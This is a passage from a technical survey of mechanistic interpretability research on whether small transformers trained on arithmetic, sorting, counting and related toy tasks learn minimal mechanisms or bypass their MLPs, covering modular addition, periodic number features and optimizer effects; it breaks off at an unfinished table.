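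The heads in the Discrete Transformer could learn in a similar way. A head's contribution depends on its read-out weight and on how closely its attention matches the right position, and each of these learns faster when the other is already large. But Zhang, Saxe and Latham derive their result for gradient flow in two-layer networks, and AdamW's nearly equal steps would reduce a head's early lead. They also leave open which layers gain units in a transformer with skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each block, so their result doesn't settle whether training favours the read-out or the MLP.

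The theory suggests why larger networks might contain more duplicates. When more heads draw their starting weights from the same distribution, the largest values lie closer together, so the leading heads grow at more similar times. In simulations of linear attention, Zhang, Saxe and Latham found the shorter plateaus this predicts. Larger starting weights also shortened the plateaus, although learning still moved roughly from simple to complex with intermediate starting weights. Heads growing at similar times could be one reason why the Discrete Transformer's extra heads often copy the same number.

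The optimizer also affects when different heads learn. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) study Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix's update so that all its nonzero singular values are about 1. In the three-weight model, where every matrix is a single number, this again gives equal-sized steps. They prove that for linear attention, under certain assumptions about the starting weights, gradient flow learns one head at a time, while a simplified version of Muon learns all heads at once.

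They also tested ordinary softmax attention in a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer. The task was to continue a sequence that moves around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip, such as 1, 4, 7, 2 for a skip of 3. Training included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. With plain gradient descent on small random batches, the network handled the unseen skip almost as well as the skip of 2, and one head contributed more than the other. With the Muon optimizer, the two heads contributed more equally, and the network did poorly on the unseen skip.

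The experiment links an optimizer to the internal mechanism of a small transformer. However, the two networks also compute different functions, since their outputs differ on the unseen skip.

### ReLU, attention and annealing

The three-weight model leaves out ReLU, attention and annealing, and each could change the result. Without constant terms, an MLP needs one ReLU unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. If both signs are equally common, each unit learns from half of the examples. Under gradient flow, the final condition then becomes

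a + b₀²eᵃ = 1.

For b₀ = 0.1 this raises the direct share from 0.94 to 0.97, and for b₀ = 0.5 from 0.42 to 0.56. The ReLU slows the MLP's learning even when the task is linear. But if a constant term keeps a single unit active on every input, that unit behaves as it does in the model without ReLU.

The path for the previous number is less direct because an attention head must first learn to retrieve it. An MLP that adds the two numbers depends on the same head, so it still learns later than the read-out, but the gap is smaller for the read-out of the previous number than for that of the current one.

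The Discrete Transformer's training adds noise to the model's choices, and this noise could favour the bypass even with AdamW. The read-out receives every entry in the stream unchanged, while an MLP reads a noisy selection. If this selection adds random error with variance s² to the deeper path's input, the average squared error for solutions with a + p = 1 is p²s², which is zero only if the deeper path carries nothing. Training would therefore reduce the MLP's share whatever the relative speed of the two paths. The noise loses its effect once one entry scores far above the others, but by then the read-out may already be doing the addition.

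The same reasoning about noise wrongly predicts an even split between the duplicate heads. If two heads make independent random errors, giving each a weight of 0.5 halves the variance of a single head. The lopsided weights suggest that one head received more weight for another reason, such as a better starting attention pattern.

Teney and colleagues showed that architecture can strongly affect training. On some algorithmic tasks, standard transformers varied widely in speed and accuracy across random seeds, and new nonlinear functions made training much more consistent. Teney and colleagues did not examine which mechanisms the networks learned. To separate the causes of the bypass, researchers could retrain the network for the sum, switching to plain gradient descent, removing weight decay and removing noise one at a time, and measure the MLP's share after each change. Zhang and colleagues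 do not report such runs.

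## Evidence from ordinary small transformers

The Discrete Transformer's bypass may result from its special design. Ordinary small transformers can help test this, because their blocks write into a shared stream and their attention stays soft. Among these, the network with the task closest to the sum tracks a running total, and it does use its MLP. The clearest example of an unused part is in networks trained to sort, many of which make no use of an entire attention layer.

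A block is *unused* if the trained network gives the same outputs without it, and *dispensable* if the network can do without it after the other weights are adjusted. Only an unused block is evidence that training settled on a bypass. The network that sends half of the addition through its MLP uses the MLP, but the MLP is dispensable because doubling the remaining read-out weights after removing it makes every answer right again.

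### The sign of a running total

In November 2023 Callum McDougall published a puzzle, *Mech Interp Challenge* (TheMcDouglas, 2023), about a transformer that classifies the running total of a sequence as negative, zero or positive. For the inputs 0, 1, −3, 2, 1, 1 the totals are 0, 1, −2, 0, 1, 2, so the third answer is "negative" and the fourth is "zero". The transformer had one attention head and one MLP, and McDougall trained it with Adam and weight decay.

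The head attends equally to every position so far, so at position t it outputs the average of the first t numbers, multiplied by a fixed matrix, as Dan Wilhelm proves in his solution to the puzzle. The average is the total divided by t, so it has the same sign as the total.

From this average, the read-out alone gets more than half of the answers right. It goes wrong mainly when the average is close to zero, where it usually answers "zero". The trained network depends on its MLP to correct these cases. Some of the MLP's neurons respond to a positive average and raise the score for "positive", and others do the same for negative averages.

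Wilhelm then removed the MLP and rewired the rest of the network by hand. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but the loss rose. The task could therefore be solved without the MLP, even though the trained network used it.

A short calculation shows why the repair can work. Suppose the read-out scores "negative" as −km, "zero" as c and "positive" as km, where m is the average, c is above zero and the highest score wins. When the total is zero, m is also zero, so "zero" wins. At position t, the smallest nonzero average has size 1/t, so the other answers are right as long as k/t is larger than c. For sequences of up to 20 numbers, c = 5 and k = 200 are enough. The softmax then gives the right answer a probability of at least 98.7%, and larger values of c and k can bring it arbitrarily close to 100%.

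Wilhelm also designed an attention-only circuit with 38 weights and a smaller loss than the trained network. So the trained mechanism was not the simplest one known, in parts or in weights, and a lower loss does not explain why training found it. Weight decay might explain it, though with only one trained network this is a guess. The average shrinks as the sequence gets longer, so a read-out without an MLP needs a steep slope, 200 in the example above. In the three-weight model of the previous section, weight decay limits the direct path to a slope of 1, and the deeper path supplies the rest.

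### Attention that only widens the margin

The attention layer can also learn a more elaborate mechanism than the task requires. The MAJORITY task asks whether a string of bits contains more 1s than 0s. A one-layer transformer can solve it with all its attention-score weights set to zero. The network then attends equally to every bit, computes the share of 1s, and checks whether that share exceeds one half.

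In one informal experiment, ten very small networks trained with Adam on 11-bit strings learned this task and then classified 301-bit strings without error. Each network had one attention head, no MLP and a single number per position, and averaged the head's outputs over all positions before the final threshold. In all ten, each position attended about three times as strongly to a bit of its own value as to a bit of the other value, rather than equally to all bits. This ratio corresponds to a difference in attention score of about 1.10.

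Some algebra suggests why training arrives at this number. Let p be the share of 1s, and let each position attend r times as strongly to its own kind. The average that reaches the threshold is then

f(p) = rp²/(rp + 1 − p) + p(1 − p)/(p + r(1 − p)).

Equal attention means r = 1, which gives f(p) = p. Near an even split, the slope of f is (r² + 4r − 1)/(r + 1)². It rises from 1 at r = 1 to a maximum of 1.25 at r = 3, where the difference in score is ln 3, or about 1.10. With six 1s among eleven bits, the average at r = 3 is 0.557 instead of 0.545. The learned attention moves close votes further from the threshold, which makes the network more confident but isn't necessary for the right answer.

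Removal tests that measure only accuracy would miss this. Because f(p) is above one half exactly when p is, switching a network with a threshold of one half to equal attention would change none of its answers. The attention pattern would look unused even though the network relied on it for its confidence. A safer test also compares the loss.

Spare capacity did not lead to a simpler solution on this task. Six of ten networks trained with AdamW and 1,024 numbers per position failed outright.

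### Adding the carried one

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained six networks from different random seeds to add three-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. Each network had two layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP, and all six added perfectly. Kruthoff then set the final MLP's output to zero and changed nothing else. The table gives the networks' average accuracy on each digit of the answer after this change.

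| Type of sum | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carrying | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| Carry into the hundreds only | 14% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry into the tens only | 89% | 10% | 99% |
| Carry into both | 14% | 1% | 99% |

Where a carry was needed, the wrong digits were one too low. A network without its final MLP would typically answer 375 instead of 385 for 147 + 238. A second test suggests that the attention layer just before the MLP determines whether the network carries. When Kruthoff removed the more important of that layer's two heads, the networks still carried whenever they should, but they also added an unnecessary one in many other sums.

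This division of labour partly resembles the Discrete Transformer's, in which plain sums skip the MLPs and nonlinear steps need them. But without the final MLP, 4% to 10% of the digits in sums that need no carrying come out one too high, so the MLP has some effect on these sums too. All sums also pass through the first layer, which has its own MLP. And because the inputs are digit symbols, the networks must learn even 2 + 3 as a combination of vectors, whereas the Discrete Transformer can add the two numbers directly.

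It is unclear whether this is the simplest mechanism for the task, because Kruthoff did not compare it with a minimal hand-built one. One-layer networks never reached perfect accuracy. Three-layer networks divided the computation in the same way, and three 7-billion-parameter language models showed tentative signs of the same division. Other networks trained on addition instead use periodic functions of the numbers.

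### Sorting with one attention layer or two

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) later studied how the mechanism varies between training runs. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, given in random order, from smallest to largest, which one attention layer can do. Each layer had one head and one MLP, and the networks had no positional encoding. The runs differed only in their random starting weights.

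Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from trained networks without repairing anything. Some networks kept an accuracy of 100%, and the others dropped to about 0%. In the networks that kept their accuracy, the second layer had almost never attended to the number the network was about to output, so it had probably never learned a role. Training did leave a block unused in these networks, but that block was an attention layer, and both MLPs stayed in place throughout.

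The starting weights largely determined how often this happened. The figures below are for numbers from 1 to 128, with 100 networks per row.

| Scale of starting weights, layer 1 | Scale of starting weights, layer 2 | Networks that use both attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

When both attention layers started with weights of equal scale, 74% of the networks skipped the second layer. That share is specific to these settings, since raising one layer's starting scale by 20% or 30% determines whether the networks skip the second layer, depending on which layer is raised. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with the larger starting weights learns first and may finish the task before the other contributes, much like the race between paths in the previous section.

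Networks also tended to use more layers when the task was harder. Nearly all used one attention layer when the numbers went up to 64, and most used two when the numbers went up to 512. For numbers up to 256, widening the residual stream from 32 to 80 values per position cut the share of networks that used both layers from 100% to zero. Greater width favoured the simpler mechanism, whereas adding layers to the Discrete Transformer made its programs longer.

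The simpler mechanism, which uses one attention layer, cannot sort a run of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in random order, although networks that use both layers can. A random draw of 16 numbers from 128 gives such a run about once in 10¹⁸ tries, and training covered roughly 250 million sequences, so it almost certainly never included one. On longer lists, where the numbers lie closer together, networks that use one attention layer make mistakes, while those that use both stay almost perfectly accurate.

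The networks therefore learned two functions that agree on nearly all the training data, so the experiment does not isolate a preference between mechanisms that compute the same function. But it shows that the simpler mechanism does not always generalize more widely.

The second attention layer helps by searching a smaller range. In networks that use both layers, the first layer attends most strongly to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%. Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to chosen numbers while the current number was 250. The second layer's attention usually landed between 250 and the chosen number. It moved up as the chosen number increased, then levelled off at around 300. The first layer seems to supply a rough upper limit, and the second searches below it for the next number.

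The result reverses when the task is to find the smallest number in a list. The same architecture again produced some networks that used one attention layer and some that used both, but those using one did better on longer lists. Networks using both layers made mistakes when many numbers lay close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. However, they did better than the others on lists with repeated numbers. If the second-smallest number appears n times, an attention head gives the minimum more weight than all n copies combined only if the minimum's score is higher than theirs by more than ln n. A second layer may help achieve that precision.

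### Finding the indirect object

A sentence that begins "When John and Mary met, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced this task to three names and a marker. The correct answer is "Mary" for "John, Mary, John" and "John" for "John, Mary, Mary". Six names give 60 such sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the accuracies below are for sequences the networks had seen. Adhikari deliberately left out MLPs, so the experiment can test whether training finds the simplest use of attention, but not whether networks learn to bypass their MLPs.

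A one-layer network with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, because the wrong name appears twice. A head that raises the score of every name it attends to can favour the wrong name or produce a tie, and a head that lowers those scores favours names that are not in the sequence.

With two heads, the network was right every time. If c is the vector of the correct name and w is the vector of the wrong one, the first head's output points mostly along c + w and the second head's mostly along c − w. The sum of c + w and c − w is 2c.

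Two heads are the fewest that worked, but each head could be simpler. Suppose the first head always averages the first two names and the second always copies the third name, which the read-out subtracts. The result is

(c + w)/2 − w = (c − w)/2,

which favours the correct name, and neither head needs to look at what the names are. In the trained network, the second head's attention changes with the order of the names, so it learned a content-dependent pattern where a fixed one would do.

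Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each. The second head came to depend on the first during training, although the two could have worked independently, as in the one-layer network. Removing the first layer's output from the vectors that determine where the second head attends cut accuracy by nearly 100%, and removing it from the values that the second head copies cut accuracy by about 93%. The study describes only one network of each kind, so how often this happens is unknown.

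### Two ways to count

Sometimes the architecture limits the solutions that training can find. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer networks to report how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. For A, B, D, D, B, B the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments used sequences of ten symbols from an alphabet of 32. The only route to the output runs through the MLP, so no solution can bypass it completely, but the MLP's share of the computation can vary a great deal.

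One mechanism, relation-based counting, does most of its computation in attention. Each position compares its symbol with every other, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the total score at a B is 3. An MLP with a single hidden unit can read off this total.

In inventory-based counting, the MLP has one hidden unit for each symbol in the alphabet, and the mixing layer can treat all symbols alike. In the six-symbol example, suppose the mixing layer adds to the stream two sevenths of the current position's symbol vector and one seventh of the vector at every other position. The stream also keeps one full copy of the current symbol, so at a B it contains 1 + 4/7 of B. The hidden unit for B subtracts 8/7, leaving 3/7, which represents a count of 3. The units for the other symbols stay at zero because their inputs are below 8/7.

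A detail such as softmax can determine which of these mechanisms a network uses. Softmax attention weights always add up to 1, so their total doesn't depend on the number of matches, and networks with ordinary softmax attention needed about 32 hidden units to count well. Adding a special token at the start of the sequence makes the mechanism that needs fewer hidden units possible again. If that token scores as highly as a match, and symbols that do not match get almost no attention, then its weight is 1/(1 + n) when the symbol occurs n times. The weight is 1/4 at a B and 1/2 at the A, and one or two hidden units can distinguish these values.

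A network with a start token and at least 32 hidden units could use either mechanism, so a preference for the simpler one would show up in these networks. Behrens and colleagues checked the MLP's weight matrix for the sign of an inventory, which is 32 strong directions followed by a sharp drop. The drop was weaker in networks that could use either mechanism, but some of them closely resembled the networks that could only use an inventory. The study does not establish which mechanism training tends to produce when both are possible.

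*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, part of a monthly series inspired by McDougall's, describes a later network that counts without an MLP. The network has two attention layers and 9,600 parameters, and it outputs the number of distinct symbols among ten with 100% accuracy. Attention could do this by marking each symbol's first appearance in one layer and averaging the marks in the next. The network shows that counting does not require an MLP, but since its designers left the MLP out, it is not evidence that training would ignore one.

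### Storing facts and labelling pairs

Another set of informal experiments trained one-layer transformers to memorise a random label for each of many pairs of tokens, switching off parts of the architecture before training. On this task, where the answers follow no rule, the MLP mattered far more than any other part. Learned attention did no better than equal attention. It also did no better than a version with no attention, which gave each position its own set of token vectors and added the two vectors. Learned attention can imitate equal attention, so its weaker results must come from difficulties in training.

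In this task, attention only needs to add the two tokens together, and the MLP turns the sum into a label. Networks without an MLP still stored some pairs, because picking the label with the highest score is itself nonlinear. Since these comparisons use separately trained networks, they measure how much each part adds to what a network can learn, not whether a particular trained network left a part unused. Random labels also rule out a short program, since no description of them is shorter than the table itself. The hand-coded weights in these experiments stored about a tenth as many facts as trained weights did, so there is still no simple design that performs as well.

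With labels that follow a rule, the token vectors can take over much of the work. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a network that labelled pairs of numbers, x and y, as 0 or 1. The token vectors did almost everything, the MLPs computed a simple function, and the attention layers did very little. One condition in the labelling rule was x² < 200√y. In logarithms this becomes

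2 ln x − ½ ln y < ln 200,

so one table of values for x and another for y, added together, leave only a comparison to make. The full rule combined several such conditions, which gives the MLPs something to do.

### Networks with frozen random blocks

A block can also be useful without any training. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas froze every attention layer and MLP at its random starting weights and trained only the input vectors and the read-out. The networks had two layers and 1,024 values per position. Each figure is the median test accuracy of ten networks.

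| Task | Input vectors and read-out trained | Read-out alone trained |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 92.3% |

The input vectors have to encode the data in a form that the random blocks can process usefully; a linear read-out of what those blocks compute is not enough on its own. With suitable input vectors, the network can run an algorithm through untrained blocks, so an MLP whose weights have barely moved from their starting values may still be essential to the output.

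These networks are simple only in the number of directions they use. For modular addition, ten directions in the residual stream account for 45% of the variation after the last layer, compared with 14% in fully trained networks. But those directions are spread over nearly all of the 1,024 values, and the ten most active values account for only about 3% of the variation, so the same computation is very complex if measured by the number of active values.

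The method also depends on width. With 16 values per position, the frozen networks reached 1.3% accuracy on modular addition, while fully trained ones reached 97.2%. Memorisation is harder still for frozen networks. Zhong and Andreas tested networks with 128 values per position on 262,144 random associations. The fully trained network learned 80.5% of them and the frozen one learned 4.5%. The fully trained network stored 2.88 bits of information per trained weight, compared with 0.41 for the frozen one.

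## Addition and subtraction by periodic features

Several transformers trained to add or subtract whole numbers use sines and cosines, even for tasks that a weighted sum could solve. These networks are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that training produces short mechanisms. The Discrete Transformer receives numbers as quantities, but these networks receive each number or digit as a token with its own learned vector, called an embedding. Nothing in the input marks 7 as closer to 8 than to 50. The network scores every candidate token and outputs the one with the highest score.

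### A linear rule for choosing a token

Token inputs do not rule out a bypass. The embedding can place each number a at distance a along one direction, and attention can bring a and b together. The read-out can then score each candidate answer c with the formula that Yang and colleagues use to point an attention head at a chosen position, now aimed at a + b:

2c(a + b) − c².

The candidate c = a + b scores highest. For 3 + 5, the candidates 7, 8 and 9 score 63, 64 and 63. Each candidate's score is 2c(a + b) − c². Since c is fixed for each candidate, the score is linear in a + b, and the rule needs no MLP. Subtraction works the same way, with a − b in place of a + b.

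The rule is short, but it needs large weights. As in attention, a lead of 1 over the neighbours' scores is too small, because softmax then gives the right answer a probability of only about 56%. Reaching 99% requires scores about 5.3 times as large. If the answers run up to 198, the weights 2c run up to 396 even before this scaling.

Subtracting 198 from every weight leaves the ranking unchanged and halves the largest weight, but the differences between weights must remain. Candidate c must score at least 1 higher than c + 1 when the sum is c, and at least 1 lower when the sum is c + 1, so neighbouring weights must differ by at least 2. Larger embeddings would allow smaller read-out weights, but this only moves the large values from the read-out matrix to the embedding matrix.

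### Why wrapping around breaks the rule

Modular addition starts again from zero when the sum reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The linear rule fails here because the answer 3 must score highest both when a + b is 3 and when it is 15. The score for 3 minus the score for 7 is linear in a + b, so if it is positive at 3 and 15, it is also positive at 7, where the answer 7 should score highest.

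A better embedding does not help, for much the same reason that no formula f(a) + g(b) gives the larger of two numbers. Each value of a and each value of b occurs once among the 12 pairs whose answer is 3 and once among the 12 whose answer is 7. The score for 3 minus the score for 7 would therefore have the same total over both sets, which is impossible because the difference must be positive for every pair in the first set and negative for every pair in the second.

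A plain weighted sum cannot solve modular addition, so a network needs a nonlinear step that combines the two numbers, either in an MLP or in attention that depends on the tokens. A network's use of its MLP for this step is therefore not evidence against a bias toward simple mechanisms.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 hidden units in its MLP. It works in four steps:

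1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. Attention and the MLP compute the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The read-out gives candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is a weighted sum of the two values from step 2.
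4. The read-out adds these scores over several frequencies.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency can rank the candidates correctly, but with k = 1 the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest candidate, 16 places away, scores about 2.6. No cosine or sine in this sum needs a weight larger than 1.

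Ablation supported this account. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it. The path around the MLP contributed little to the output, the opposite of what happens in the Discrete Transformer's program for the sum.

Nanda and colleagues trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks first memorised these pairs and began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. A memorised table fits the training pairs as well as the rotation does, so the switch suggests a preference for functions with shorter descriptions. But the switch did not occur without regularization, and the main experiment used strong weight decay, so the preference came at least partly from a penalty that the researchers added.

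The circle is a common result in this field. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts it with neural collapse, a theory of how trained classifiers arrange their classes. The theory predicts P − 1 dimensions for P classes. For addition modulo 113, that would be 112 dimensions, whereas a circle needs two.

### The clock and the pizza

The products in step 2 are awkward to compute with ReLU units. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a mechanism that avoids these products. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention weights fixed to be equal.

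With fixed attention, the network averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. The network can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints for each answer fall into a pair of opposite slices. They call the version that uses products the clock algorithm.

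The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a trained pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

They then mixed ordinary and fixed attention in varying proportions. More ordinary attention made the clock more common, but wider networks needed a larger share of it before the clock became dominant. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings circular enough to be included in this comparison. Some of the others had embeddings that formed a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their mechanisms in detail.

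In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different. They re-examined a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and grouped its MLP neurons by frequency. The neurons' inputs formed the same flat disc as in a pizza network, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

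*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In one pizza network, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond to numbers about four places away, because their period is 59/15, or roughly 3.9. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate is in every set.

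If these accounts are right, training tends to find the version that needs only sums and ReLU, which fits a bias toward mechanisms that are easy to build from the available parts. But training does not minimize the number of parts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and its starting weights largely determined which one. Together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.

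One frequency could give the right answer the highest score of the 23 candidates, but its lead over the next candidate would be as small as 0.04. If all 11 frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 11 and every other candidate scores −1/2. The extra frequencies therefore raise the probability the network assigns to the right answer, which lowers its loss.

The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports that a transformer learned only a few frequencies, which varied with the random seed, whereas an MLP trained on modular addition learned all of them.

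### A network that subtracts

Ordinary subtraction is a better test because a linear rule can solve it. In one informal experiment, a researcher trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on two-digit subtraction. Given 16 − 46, the network outputs a minus sign and then 30.

The trained network relied on its MLP to choose the sign of a − b, although a linear function would have been enough. The sign is always correct if the difference between the "plus" and "minus" scores is a − b + 1/2, which is a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. In the trained network, "plus" had the higher score by default. When b was larger than a, ReLU units lowered the score for "plus" and raised the score for "minus" in proportion to b − a. The contributions that bypassed the MLP were negligible.

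The size of the difference, |a − b|, isn't linear in a and b, but the sign token makes a linear solution possible. Once the network has produced the sign, one attention head attends to the larger number, L, and another attends to the smaller, S. The read-out could then give candidate c the score 2c(L − S) − c². Instead, the network passes both numbers through the MLP, where the input to each neuron is approximately

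m(L − S) + n + A cos(ωL + φ) + B cos(ωS + ψ).

The constants differ between neurons, and ω takes one of three main values, with periods of about 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1. Applying ReLU to the sum of two waves creates products of waves, as in the rotation algorithm. The read-out combines these products with the linear part to get scores that depend on L − S.

When the researcher replaced the inputs of all neurons with this formula, accuracy fell only from 99.94% to 99.92%. The account of what happens after the ReLU is less certain. A formula for the neurons' outputs gave only 20% accuracy, which rose to 98.8% after the researcher multiplied the term with the products by 2π.

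This network is a counterexample to a bias toward the shortest mechanism, if length is measured by the number of parts. Attention and the read-out could have produced both the sign and the number without the MLP, but the network used its MLP for both. This is only one network, though, and its mixture of linear and periodic features suggests that the two kinds have different roles. The linear features can favour numbers of about the right size, while the periodic features separate close candidates that the linear features barely distinguish.

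### One digit at a time

Adding ordinary numbers involves modular addition when the numbers are split into digits. The units digit of 7 + 8 is 5, because digits wrap around at 10. A score that adds one term for each digit therefore can't give the correct units digit, even though the total is linear in the digits.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. It outputs the highest digit first, so it cannot start with the units and carry leftward as people do on paper. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the network divides the work among three heads:

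- One head adds the two digits in the same column, ignoring any carry, which gives ten possible results.
- Another checks the column to the right, where the digits may add up to less than 9, exactly 9, or more.
- The third checks whether the column after that produces a carry.

There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP stores the correct digit for each, though they have not tested this directly. In their ablations on sums without carrying, disabling the head for the same column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, whereas disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

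The mechanism fails when a carry travels across several columns, as in 445 + 555 = 1000. Such sums are rare in random training data, so a mechanism that looks only two columns ahead has a low average loss. It is simpler than full addition but computes a slightly different function.

The task also changes when a token can hold several digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on addition, with a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. When the answer took up several tokens, the models had to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and they learned circular features. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies were possible, and the features they learned depended on the optimizer. This difference fits the derivation above, since only sums that wrap around require a nonlinear step, but it does not show that any model with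 single-token answers learned the linear rule.

### A helix in language models

Periodic features also appear in language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model represents the numbers from 0 to 99 as a generalised helix, a line combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on the circle of period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle of period 2 shows whether it is even.

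In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed much of this by replacing internal values with fitted ones and measuring the effect on the right answer's score. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b.

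The models represent numbers along a line but do not add along it, probably because the results would be inaccurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested addition along a line using GPT-J's representations. They fitted a line to the numbers from 0 to 99, added pairs of positions on it, and picked the number nearest to each result. The line explained 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

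A rough calculation shows why. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833. If 0.3% of that is error, a typical number is misplaced by about 1.6. The comparison involves three such errors, one for each number added and one for the answer. If they are independent and normally distributed, their combined size is typically about 2.7, and it is below 0.5, as a right answer requires, only about 14% of the time.

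Circles tolerate much larger errors than a line does. If the numbers from 0 to 99 are spread along a line of length 2, neighbours are 0.02 apart. On a circle of the same width with period 10, they are 0.62 apart. The numbers 8 and 18 share a point on this circle, but they have different positions on the line and on the circle of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise suggest that the circles protect against errors in an imprecise representation.

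The features may not originate in arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in how often each number occurs in text. The periods alone do not show that a model can use them. A transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text both had these periods, but a linear classifier could read a number's last digit only from the transformer's embeddings.

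Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested the effect of pre-training more directly. After further training on sums of numbers up to 260, the language model GPT-2-XL answered 99.74% of new problems correctly. Its MLPs mainly estimated the size of the answer, and its attention layers mainly determined remainders, such as whether the answer was even. The same network trained on addition from random weights was less accurate and used only slowly varying features, which track the approximate size of a number. Token inputs alone therefore don't make a network learn fast periodic features. When the network started with embeddings from a pre-trained model, it reached perfect accuracy.

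*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months and weekdays as for ordinary numbers. When asked for the month six months after August, the model can add 8 and 6 to get 14, which corresponds to February. A circle of period 12 would be simpler for months alone, but a language model has to solve many related tasks, and one shared mechanism may be simpler than a separate one for each.

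### Two readings and a test that would separate them

These networks can be read as evidence against a bias toward simple mechanisms. A linear rule exists for ordinary addition and subtraction, yet the subtraction network and the language models use MLPs and several frequencies. On this reading, the bypass in the Discrete Transformer results from its design, and ordinary training has no general preference for the shortest mechanism.

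On the other reading, the format of the inputs and outputs determines which solution is simple. A network that reads and outputs plain values needs only two weights of 1 to add two numbers. A network that uses tokens must learn an embedding for every number, and these embeddings can follow a wave or a line. It must also distinguish the correct answer from neighbouring numbers, and the linear rule needs large weights and high precision to do this. The periodic rule may therefore have a smaller weight norm, even though it has more parts.

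The modular and digit-wise networks don't help distinguish between these readings, because their tasks require a nonlinear step. The language models are also weak evidence, since they may have learned their periodic features from text. The subtraction network supports the first reading if simplicity means few parts, but its periodic features are compatible with the second. Its use of an MLP to choose the sign is harder to reconcile with the second reading, because that choice has only two candidates.

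A direct test would train the same ordinary transformer on the same sums and differences, changing only the format. Inputs and outputs need to vary separately, because tokens could matter at either end. If format determines the mechanism, the likely results are:

| Input | Output | Expected mechanism |
|---|---|---|
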